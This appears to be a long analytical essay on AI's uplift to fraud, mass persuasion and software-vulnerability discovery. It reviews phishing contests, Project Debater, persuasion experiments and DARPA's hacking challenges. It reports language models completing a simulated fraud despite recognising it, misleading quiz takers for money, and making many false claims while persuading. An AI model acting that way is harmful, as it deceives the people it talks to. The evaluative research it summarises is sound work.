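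Recognising the fraud did not reliably stop a model. In 133 conversations, the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages and the buyer still paid. Whether an LLM commits this fraud therefore depends partly on how its developer trained it, which is separate from how general it is.

In similar tests by Fang and colleagues, which Squire cites, voice agents carried out common phone scams from start to finish.

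### Speed and quality in the 2016 phishing contest

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a link or giving away information. Spear phishing messages are tailored to a particular recipient. Tailoring used to take a person's time, so a criminal had to choose between sending a generic message to thousands of people and sending tailored messages to a few.

Seymour and Tully (2016), data scientists at the security firm ZeroFOX, showed that a narrow system could ease this choice. In *Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, they presented a neural network that wrote and sent short posts to individual Twitter users. They let it compete for two hours with the Forbes journalist Thomas Fox-Brewster to see who could get more people to click.

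The program won by 275 clicks to 49, but accounts differ on how many messages the journalist sent. The conference slides say about 200. A September 2017 news article, reposted on the Interesting People mailing list, gives a pace of 1.075 messages a minute, or about 129 in two hours.

| | Messages | Clicks | Clicks per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 819 | 275 | 33.6% |
| Journalist, by the slides | about 200 | 49 | 24.5% |
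| Journalist, by the pace in the 2017 article | about 129 | 49 | 38.0% |

By the slides' count, the program sent 4.1 times as many messages as the journalist and each was 1.4 times as likely to get a click, which together gave it 5.6 times as many clicks. Had it sent only 200 messages at the same success rate, it would have gotten about 67 clicks, 18 more than the journalist. By the other count, the journalist's messages were more effective, and the program got more clicks only because it sent more messages. The contest does not establish which of them wrote more effective messages, but on either count the program's lead came mostly from its speed.

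The journalist also set a low standard for comparison. This was one person who was not a professional at this work and who, according to the slides, pasted the same messages under different hashtags. The program was therefore compared with hurried copying rather than carefully tailored writing.

### From IBM's contest to Heiding's

IBM ran a contest with better human writers in 2023, after LLMs had become widely available. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Study* (October 2023), Stephanie Carruthers and a team of IBM security testers spent about 16 hours on their phishing emails, while ChatGPT produced its own in about five minutes. The emails went to roughly 1,600 people at a healthcare organisation. The human version had a click rate of 14%, compared with 11% for ChatGPT's.

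The emails written by people still did slightly better, with a click rate three percentage points higher than ChatGPT's. If the two groups were the same size, the difference was about 24 clicks. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 14, even if the emails were equally good. But ChatGPT worked nearly 200 times as fast, which would matter more to most criminals than the difference in clicks.

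IBM's explanation went beyond what its numbers showed. In its report, as quoted by SecurityWeek, IBM wrote that people "understand emotions in ways that AI can only dream of", and it also credited the human team's personalisation. This suggests that AI would need emotional understanding to match people, but IBM did not present that as a lasting barrier. Carruthers told VentureBeat, in *IBM X-Force pits ChatGPT against humans*, that AI might one day come closer to people or even beat them.

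In the next comparison, AI did as well as human experts. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, which Heiding, Lermen and colleagues released in 2024 and published in a journal in February 2026, divided 101 participants into four groups. Ordinary scam emails drew clicks from 12% of recipients. The rate was 54% both for emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient and for emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. When a person helped the AI, the rate was 56%.

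Tailored emails were thus more than four times as effective as generic ones, whoever wrote them. The three tailored groups had similar results, but this similarity is less certain. Each group had about 25 people, so a single click changed its result by four percentage points, and the study could have missed a true difference of 25 points between the experts and the AI. Heiding and colleagues chose the sample size to detect large effects, such as the one between tailored and generic emails.

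The click rates are probably higher than a criminal could expect. The participants had signed up to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, and they had supplied their affiliation and field of work, which made it easier for the system to find the right person. The system produced accurate profiles in 88% of cases. These conditions differ too much from IBM's for a comparison of the two studies to show how fast AI improved between 2023 and 2024.

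The AI system relied on general-purpose LLMs, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were far broader than the Twitter program of 2016. People had built the software around them and written the prompt templates. "Fully automated" meant that nobody intervened in the individual emails. This is still a substantial change from 2016, when the machine's clear advantage was speed. By 2024, a small study suggests, an LLM could also tailor a message about as well as an expert. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

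Defenders can use the same models. In a separate test on 381 emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. A criminal's success rate therefore depends on how well emails are filtered before they reach the reader, which the experiment with 101 participants did not measure.

Romance scams are harder to filter because an early message may simply be friendly. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial content filters on 250 simulated romance-scam conversations. The filters flagged only harmless remarks and detected none of the scams. One of the three had flagged almost 98% of simulated tax scams, which use threats and urgent demands.

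### What fraud statistics can attribute to AI

Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that phishing incidents rose by over 200% from 2019 to 2023. Most of that period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the rise is weak evidence of an effect of AI. The rest of the evidence on large-scale fraud also points to human labour. Squire cites an estimate by United Nations investigators that criminals forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked workers to run online scams. Gressel and colleagues report that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through scam-linked accounts in four years.

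Some of that money certainly came from frauds that involved AI, since compound workers used ChatGPT every day. But total losses or complaints cannot measure AI's uplift, because they do not show how much the syndicates would have stolen without it. A worker who translates a message with an LLM might otherwise have used older translation software or picked a victim who spoke the worker's own language.

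Counting the complaints that mention AI would not solve this, because victims would have to know that they had dealt with an AI. Gressel's volunteers recognised the program only after the researchers told them about it, and nobody tells real victims. People also mistake humans for machines. Each time a judge in Jones and Bergen's games chose GPT-4.5 as the human, that judge took a real person for a machine, so some victims may blame AI for a human swindler's work. Investigators can seldom correct either error by asking the culprit, because fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are ever caught, according to Gressel and colleagues.

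## Persuasion: from IBM's Project Debater to AI that beats expert persuaders

Changing political opinions on a large scale looks harder than getting one person to believe a swindler's story, because people already hold views on taxes or immigration, have heard arguments against those views, and can stop reading. In 2012, IBM began building a program that could argue such questions with a person. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) described it in *An autonomous debating system*, published in *Nature*. They knew of no other program that could take part in a full debate, and they argued that debate was a different kind of challenge from the games AI had already mastered.

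### How Project Debater worked

Project Debater competed in a shortened version of a university society debate. Both sides had 15 minutes to prepare after learning the motion. Each then gave two speeches of up to four minutes and a closing statement of up to two. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won.

The system had four modules. Argument mining searched about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences that supported or opposed the motion. Neural networks ranked these sentences by how likely they were to be relevant arguments, and other components worked out which side each one supported. The argument knowledge base held general arguments, quotations and analogies that people had written or edited. If the motion proposed a ban, for example, it could supply the argument that bans create black markets. The rebuttal module listed claims the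 opponent might make, checked a transcript of the opponent's speech for them, and picked a reply to each claim it found. The debate construction module removed repetitive arguments, grouped the rest by theme and fitted them into a template.

In its public debut in February 2019, the system debated Harish Natarajan, a former European champion, on whether to subsidise preschools. Beforehand, 79% of the audience favoured subsidies and 13% opposed them. Project Debater spoke in favour, so it could win over at most 21% of the audience, while Natarajan, who won, could win over up to 87%. Since a lopsided opening vote can distort the result, Slonim and colleagues relied mainly on ratings by online workers who read the speeches.

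These readers first rated opening speeches on 78 motions. Project Debater scored higher than every other automatic method, including a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, an early LLM. It came close to the human experts, who scored significantly higher. In another test, readers saw a human opponent's speech between two of the system's own and rated whether the system had performed decently. Its average score was at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the 78 motions. No experienced debater took the same test, so this result is weak evidence of how the system compared with people.

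Some of the system's mistakes were ones no human debater would make. On a motion about increasing the use of artificial insemination, it brought up livestock. It also sometimes ran short of material. In a further set of 36 motions, its three speeches together averaged 1,496 words on the motions where it scored best and 793 where it scored worst. Sometimes the newspapers hardly discussed the topic, and sometimes the modules discarded relevant material because its confidence scores were too low.

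### Four differences between debate and games

Slonim and colleagues built the system by decomposing debate into separate tasks, and they doubted that any other approach would work. A debater has to do so many different things that they found it "implausible to envision a monolith solution", such as a single neural network trained end to end.

They also placed chess, Go and *Jeopardy!* inside AI's "comfort zone" and debate outside it, where people still prevailed and "novel paradigms are required to make substantial progress". They gave four reasons.

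1. A game has a clear winner, so a program can play many times and learn from the results. A debate often has no clear winner.
2. The moves in a game are well defined, and a program can often calculate how good each one is. Nobody can list the possible moves in a debate, let alone put a value on them.
3. A program can win a game with tactics that people do not understand. A debater has to carry the audience along, so a strategy that people cannot follow is unlikely to win.
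4. Many game-playing programs learned from huge collections of structured data, such as complete games between people. No comparable collection of debates existed.

Both claims are of the middle strength. Neither mentions general intelligence, and Slonim and colleagues hedged the one about a single network with "seems" and "presume". They wrote about competitive debate and did not discuss propaganda or any other harmful use, although a reader could easily have concluded that automated mass persuasion was far off. *Nature* received the manuscript in May 2020, the same month OpenAI presented GPT-3, a far larger successor to the model that Project Debater had outscored.

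### Two forecasts that persuasion would come early

In an online post later in 2020, which he labelled as speculation, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued nearly the reverse, that persuasion does not require AGI. Most of the tools he had in mind, from programs that analyse an audience to chatbots, already existed in weak form, and he saw no reason why they could not improve well before AGI. He argued that language models were progressing faster than most of AI, and that a program could learn from millions of conversations, while a human propagandist got slow and unreliable feedback. He expected gradual progress, with defences improving too, but thought that even a modest shift could damage a society's ability to notice and solve its problems.

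Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar forecast in a post on 25 October 2023, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. He predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before its general intelligence surpassed that of people. He did not define "superhuman" in the post. The evidence so far supports the term only in the weaker sense of being better than experts who persuade people for a living, not in the stronger sense of having a power over people that no human has ever had.

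### Ordinary people as the standard

The first conversational tests compared LLMs with people who had no special skill. In a study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, published in May 2025, participants debated online against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* explains that some of the human and GPT-4 opponents also received personal details about the participant, such as age, job and political affiliation. GPT-4 was more likely than the human opponents to increase participants' agreement with its side.

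These human debaters had no financial stake in the outcome. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid their human persuaders for success. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A chat partner, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pushed them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The quiz takers knew the partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

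Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude recommended 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was widest when the persuader was trying to mislead them, with quiz takers following Claude on 45.7% of those questions and people on 35.4%. This is closer to a harm than what most persuasion experiments measure, since anyone who believed a false claim lost money. But most attempts to mislead failed, and Claude's influence faded as the quiz went on, while that of the human persuaders did not.

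### Does persuasion follow general capability?

If persuasion depended on general capability, the largest and most capable models should persuade best. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 LLMs for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues. A model's effect was the difference between the final ratings of the people it had tried to persuade and those of a control group.

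Size did help when everything else was equal. The researchers took open models, which anyone can download, and gave them all the same conversational training. Each tenfold increase in the computation used for a model's original training added about 1.8 points of persuasion.

The relation between computation and persuasiveness disappeared among models that companies had prepared for release in their own ways. xAI's Grok-3, which by outside estimates took about 12 times as much computation as GPT-4o, moved opinions by 9.1 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by only 8.6, although the two were thought to be the same size. The difference came from post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. In a direct comparison, the newer version led by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points that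 100 times as much computation would add according to the study's trend line.

Post-training aimed at persuasion could also make up for a model's small size. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will move the listener. They then had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, write at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to persuade most. Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took some 50 times as much computation to train.

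The researchers conclude that people with limited resources could build highly persuasive systems. However, their small model only wrote the text, and a much larger reward model, itself a version of GPT-4o, chose among its outputs. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can do the writing, but not whether the whole system could be small.

Kokotajlo had imagined programs that exploit detailed knowledge of each target, a worry many others share. In these experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence had a much larger effect, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could.

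The supposed facts were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, its claims were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. But lying did not seem to make it more persuasive. When researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. A model that makes many claims seems to persuade by their number, and more of them are false as a result.

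### Five groups of human persuaders

None of this showed that AI could beat people who are good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, released in June 2026 and revised in November. The paper reports four preregistered experiments in which persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. The AI persuaders were general-purpose models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to rely on information.

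Three of the experiments dealt with political opinions. Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic.

The researchers tried hard to find strong human opponents. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research. Another group came from a fundraising firm, where the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. The best performers in each group won up to £1,000.

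| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within their own experiment, so the figures in the last row add up to slightly more than those in the other rows. AI led every group and led on each of the ten proposals. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

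Averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. The largest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, four points below the AI. Their method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which could conceal a real exception, so they repeated the analysis without that adjustment. Fewer people then had a larger estimated effect than the AI than chance alone would produce.

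The coaching took place over two four-hour sessions. Debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and could ask what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but the gain in persuasion was only one point and could have been chance. Kokotajlo had guessed that chatbots too weak to hold a good conversation might still make good coaches. By 2026 the AI was a better persuader than the experts, but its coaching had not clearly made them more persuasive. However, he had in mind a coach that advises during the conversation, which was not tested here.

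These results bear out Altman's forecast in its modest sense. General-purpose models out-persuaded skilled, well-prepared people in text before anyone had shown that such models surpassed people across the whole range of mental abilities. It is still unknown how long Altman's "well before" will be.

### The tie at human speed

The elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each to write. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a condition in which the AI had to wait about as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length.

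The slower AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, while their sense of being understood fell by only about half as much.

The number of factual claims is a likely explanation. The AI made about 37 in a typical conversation at full speed and 12 when held back. Across the groups of people and versions of the AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. In the 2026 experiments, the AI won while using fewer emphatic words than its human rivals, which counts against Liu and colleagues' suggestion that LLMs persuade because they express more conviction than people do. Project Debater's results loosely fit the explanation based on factual claims, since its best speeches were also its longest.

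The AI was about as persuasive per message as a coached champion, so its victory looks less like a breakthrough in rhetoric. That hardly matters to a campaign that can run the model at full speed. The AI won largely because its speed let it put more arguments to the same person. A program also won the 2016 phishing contest largely because it was fast, but its speed let it reach more people.

The experiment's rules may have widened the AI's lead. To keep AI-written text out of the human messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not type while they waited for an answer. A campaign worker with a file of prepared replies would be faster, and the study does not show how much of the AI's lead would remain against such a person.

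The AI's speed also makes its errors harder to deal with. Whether participants thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

### Donations, and the same people months later

Participants can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

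On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, while those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the increase. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave larger amounts. Participants were giving from a pound that the researchers had just handed them, which is easier to part with than their own savings, and the canvassers had to work in writing. Still, the money was real, and it went to a cause that the canvassers' firm knew well.

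In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again for a follow-up they had not registered in advance. Of those who had discussed politics, 2,782 rated the proposals again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

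In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Together, the two follow-ups suggest that a single conversation has a meaningful effect for some weeks and only a faint one by the end of the year. Even that faint effect would probably not have appeared if participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

### Back to competitive debate

In these experiments, the debaters and the AI each tried to persuade other people in private, one at a time, rather than debating each other. Slonim and colleagues' claims were about a contest in front of an audience, and a smaller study comes closer to that.

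*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 written debates between Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns, and five raters judged it without knowing who had written which side. The model won 51.2% of the time, which is too close to half to show that it was better than the humans. It ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. Raters found it clearer and more confident than the humans, but no more convincing and no better supported by evidence.

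This result is much weaker than the one in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, even though two researchers worked on both studies. The model was older than most of those in the other study. The raters also read a finished exchange, so the model could not respond to their doubts, and they saw an opponent's case as well. Making many claims may count for less in that setting. Whichever explanation is right, the study does not support the idea that LLMs overwhelm skilled people in every kind of argument.

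It does settle the claim about a single network. One general-purpose model handled an entire written debate and was competitive with experienced opponents, five years after Slonim and colleagues had found such a solution implausible. The test did not include the spoken part of Project Debater's task, but Slonim's team had not named speech as the obstacle.

Some of the four differences that Slonim and colleagues saw between debate and games have held up better than others. The lack of a clear winner mattered less than they expected, because researchers could measure how far each listener's opinion moved. The 2025 reward model then gave each reply an approximate value, much as a chess program does for each move. Large collections of debates were unnecessary, since LLMs learn from ordinary text. Additional training on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations did not make the open models significantly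 more persuasive. But Slonim and colleagues were right that a persuader has to be intelligible. The models persuaded people with ordinary arguments and with facts or apparent facts.

It is hard to say whether this took a "novel paradigm", because the 2021 paper's claim did not specify what would count as one. Someone defending the paper could argue that the modern LLM is the new approach it called for. But GPT-2, which Slonim and colleagues had used as a point of comparison, already worked on the same principle, and later progress came mostly from far larger models and better post-training.

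### Ten words that could make anyone do anything

Some sceptics have a much more extreme power of persuasion in mind. The economist Bryan Caplan has said that not even the most incredible intelligence in the universe could construct ten words that would make him kill himself, because words do not work that way. He is claiming that the feat is impossible at any level of intelligence, which goes further than claiming that it would require general intelligence.

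Nothing in the experiments contradicts Caplan. The AI needed 15 minutes and dozens of claims to move average opinion by 13 points on questions such as British public policy. Slightly more than half of the people who initially opposed the proposal still did not support it afterwards. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, some people followed Claude's advice on every question and others on only one in ten. Progress in persuading many people a little is poor evidence about whether AI could completely persuade any given person.

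But mass persuasion can do harm without that sort of control. A small number of votes can decide a close election, and a propagandist does not need any particular voter. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Caplan described his estimate of the risk of an AI disaster as "very low". Yet he, too, accepts that slower methods work. Earlier in the interview, he said of television and newspapers that a normal person can hardly follow a very biased source for a long time without "picking it up".

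Altman has come to worry about something similar. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he described a model that talks to the whole world and "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone intending it. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, answered that he finds people "pretty hard to persuade". The experiments can't show who is right, because they tested deliberate persuasion, mostly in single conversations. Nobody has yet shown whether the small effect that remains after ten months would build up in a person who talks to the same model every day.

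### Use outside experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that election campaigns and covert propaganda operations already use AI to exchange messages with voters and the wider public. One of these reports is a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. AI also writes a growing share of social media posts, and hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. This evidence shows that AI takes part in political argument, but not how many opinions or votes it has changed.

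The main obstacle to mass persuasion by AI is getting people's attention. Participants in the experiments were paid about £12 an hour to have conversations that most people would never start. If one voter in a hundred had such a conversation with an AI, and it worked as well as it did in the 2026 study, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.13 points that day, and about 0.02 points would remain after several months. To have a larger effect, a campaign would have to reach far more people or reach the same people repeatedly, and platforms can make both harder by verifying users' identities. Labeling messages as AI-generated seems to offer little protection, since it has not reduced their effect in experiments.

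The net effect also depends on what the AI replaces. If a campaign uses it instead of human volunteers who would have texted the same voters, the uplift is only the difference between their effects. That difference was about six points against professional canvassers, and 1.5 points against human persuaders as a whole after months had passed. If nobody else would have contacted the voters, the uplift is the AI's whole effect. Hackenburg and colleagues know of no good figures on how often each case occurs, and identify this as a question for future research.

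## Finding software flaws: from the 2016 hacking machines to 2026

Many attacks on computer systems begin with a programming mistake. Finding such mistakes can take patience and ingenuity, because the searcher has to notice what the programmer missed. But a machine that searches code doesn't have to persuade anyone, and it can often confirm a finding by running the program. People had automated part of this work long before LLMs, and in 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held a contest in which only machines competed.

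### What automated testing could already find

A bug is any mistake in a program. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Machine Learning to Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (January 2019) that any large modern software package has hundreds or thousands of bugs. Some bugs are also vulnerabilities, and an attacker who learns of an exploitable one can use it against the system. Software companies therefore keep releasing patches, which correct programs already in use. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's own developers do not know about.

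The main automated way to look for flaws is fuzzing, which means feeding a program enormous numbers of partly random inputs and watching for crashes. It works without any information about what the program is for. According to the security company Rapid7's *Why the Robot Hackers Aren't Here (Yet)*, published in July 2021, the method is so powerful that many people discover zero-days while still learning to use it. But nobody can predict what a fuzzer will find, and a person still has to work out why each crash happened and whether it matters. Other tools treat a program as a problem in logic and calculate whether any input could put it in a forbidden state.

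DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge tested how far such methods could go without human help. In August 2016, at the DEF CON hacker conference, seven automated systems spent ten hours finding, exploiting and patching flaws. According to *Carnegie Mellon team wins AI security battle royale*, a news report from the time carried by techyes, a system called Mayhem took a clear lead in the tenth of 95 rounds and won, even though it broke down and scored nothing in some later rounds. Mayhem then entered the conference's contest for human teams and finished last.

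The 2016 machines combined fuzzing with logical analysis and used no LLMs. They worked on programs that the organisers had written for the contest, on a special operating system, so the result was weak evidence about ordinary software. But it did show that narrow systems, with nothing like general intelligence, could find and fix some flaws. It remained unclear how many other flaws a machine could find.

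### Schneier's bet and his readers' objections

In his 2019 essay, Schneier thought machine learning was well suited to finding vulnerabilities, because going through code line by line is tedious work of the kind computers do well, once someone can teach them what a vulnerability looks like. He saw "every reason" to expect such systems to improve and "some reason" to expect them to become very good eventually. He suggested that in a decade or so, programmers might see vulnerabilities as a thing of the past, because their tools would remove them before release. "Not only is this future possible, but I would bet on it", he wrote. He also expected a dangerous period first, when attackers would use the same tools to find hundreds or thousands of flaws in existing software, some of them in devices that nobody could patch.

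Some commenters on Schneier's essay disagreed strongly. One, posting as Impossibly Stupid, argued that conventional tools had already found the easy flaws and that "no tool short of genuine AI" would find the rest, which depended on the meaning of code spread over many lines and several machines. This is one of the few recorded claims of the strongest kind, though it comes from an anonymous commenter. Another, JohnnyS, compared the prospect to fusion power, always almost there, and argued that security is unlike other computing work because the opponent is an imaginative, creative human mind. A third, tfb, said that neural networks had learned to recognise cats from billions of labelled pictures, but that no comparable collection of labelled bugs existed.

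Professional opinion was also divided. *Automating Cyber Attacks*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected machine learning to help find vulnerabilities but predicted that attackers would adopt it less than many people thought, partly because existing automation already met many attackers' needs.

### Rapid7's argument

Rapid7's 2021 article made the most careful case for doubt. Its author was an officer of DEF CON's AI Village, a group interested in this use of AI, and wanted the research to succeed.

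The article began with disappointing results. In 2017 researchers from Queensland University of Technology and the software company Oracle compared several machine-learning methods with Oracle's conventional analysis tool, Parfait, which did far better. A program from the University of Oslo had learned to attack a simulated website, but the skill did not seem to carry over to other settings. By 2021 Microsoft was using the LLM GPT-3 to write code from ordinary language, but Rapid7 gave this little weight because finding bugs was "an entirely different problem" from creating code.

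Rapid7 began its explanation with machine learning, in which a program takes inputs and outputs and works out a function that could connect them. Suppose the inputs are 1, 3, 7, 11 and 2, and the outputs are 3, 7, 15, 23 and 5. After the first pair, the program might try f(x) = 3x. That would give 9 for an input of 3, where the true output is 7, so the program would switch to f(x) = 2x + 1, which fits all five pairs. It has found the rule, but in Rapid7's view it does not understand what it has learned.

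A function with two adjustable numbers is easy to approximate in this way, but one that turns a label such as "cat" into a picture is much harder. Rapid7 expected the function needed for security to be harder still, because its input may be a few dozen lines of code scattered across several files, and its output must be the kind of vulnerability those lines create together. The program would have to capture what the code means at a given point and how the code got there, beyond recognising flaws that resemble old ones.

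Rapid7 compared this to SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, in which a program must decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. It concluded that repurposing existing methods, including transformers (the type of neural network behind LLMs), "will not suffice". It said researchers would first have to find new ways to represent code and then develop algorithms that could learn from them.

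The article also hedges, saying that AI is good at some tasks and that bug finding may not be one of them, "at least not yet". No later success could contradict that statement. The claim about transformers is riskier because it rules out a particular route. It is a claim of middle strength, since the article treats understanding and new methods as necessary but does not mention general intelligence.

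### DARPA's second contest, 2025

By late 2024, LLMs had begun to find real flaws. In November, Schneier (2024) wrote in *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities* that AI systems "aren't very good at it yet" but were improving. He wrote that a future in which most software had no easily found flaws was "not even remotely" here. He then added a line to the post to report that Google's LLM had just discovered an exploitable zero-day.

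DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, repeated the idea of the 2016 contest with ordinary software and LLMs. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on 53 tasks drawn from real open-source projects. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on LLMs. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, most newly written so that no LLM could have seen them in training.

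According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They patched 43 of the planted flaws and also found 18 real ones. The average cost was about $152 per task.

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) gives a lower figure, crediting one AI system with finding 77% of the planted flaws. But all seven systems together found the 54 flaws. The percentage comes from DARPA's first announcement, which put the number of planted flaws at 70. DARPA later corrected that number.

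The contest also provides a rare measure of how much understanding the task takes. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same software in ideal conditions, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, so more than half could be found without understanding the code. The competing systems found at least 20 of the 29 that the fuzzer missed. Zhang and colleagues describe LLM reasoning as essential for many of the flaws the fuzzer missed, but they warn that each system combined so many methods that nobody can credit a particular success to any one method.

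The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. One reason is that Java programs often accept only input with a meaningful structure, which random changes tend to destroy. The scores of four finalists show a matching pattern.

| Team | Main approach to finding flaws | Points in C | Points in Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (overall winner) | Many methods, with and without LLMs | 52.6 | 27.0 |
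| 42-b3yond-6ug | Conventional testing, with LLMs in support | 49.1 | 21.1 |
| Theori | LLM agents | 22.7 | 31.6 |
| Fuzzing Brain | LLMs, with little work on fuzzing | 22.6 | 29.7 |

The two systems that invested most in conventional testing did best on C, while the two that relied most on LLMs did best on Java. This evidence is only suggestive, because some systems broke down. Theori's stopped working partway through the contest and lost points in C as a result, and Team Atlanta's failed on a Java project that contained seven of the 23 Java flaws.

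System breakdowns affected the results in 2025, as they had in 2016. Team Atlanta finished with 392.8 points and the runner-up, Trail of Bits, with 219.4, but Atlanta built most of its lead after close rivals' systems had stopped working. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques alone would have finished in the top three. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta, so their emphasis on reliability gives their own side less credit for ingenuity.

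The organisers had an interest in calling the contest a success, but the competitors do seem to have changed their minds about AI. Andrew Carney, who ran the programme for DARPA, said members of the community had gone from being sceptical of AI to using and promoting it. In a conversation that DARPA published, a speaker recalled teams realising that AI systems "had a ton to add".

### Claude Mythos Preview

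The 2025 systems combined many parts and had taken their teams two years to build. In April 2026 Anthropic reported stronger results from a single general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic judged that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

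Claude Mythos Preview's findings include a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. The developers have since patched both. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found these flaws, and nearly all the others, with no human help after an initial request. The search that uncovered the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

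Mythos Preview was a sudden improvement over Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month earlier, the company had described Opus as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In several hundred attempts on already patched flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus produced a working exploit only twice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also obtained working exploits by asking the model in the evening and returning the next morning. This was a large gain for people who could not have done the work themselves, though engineers at an AI company are not typical members of the public.

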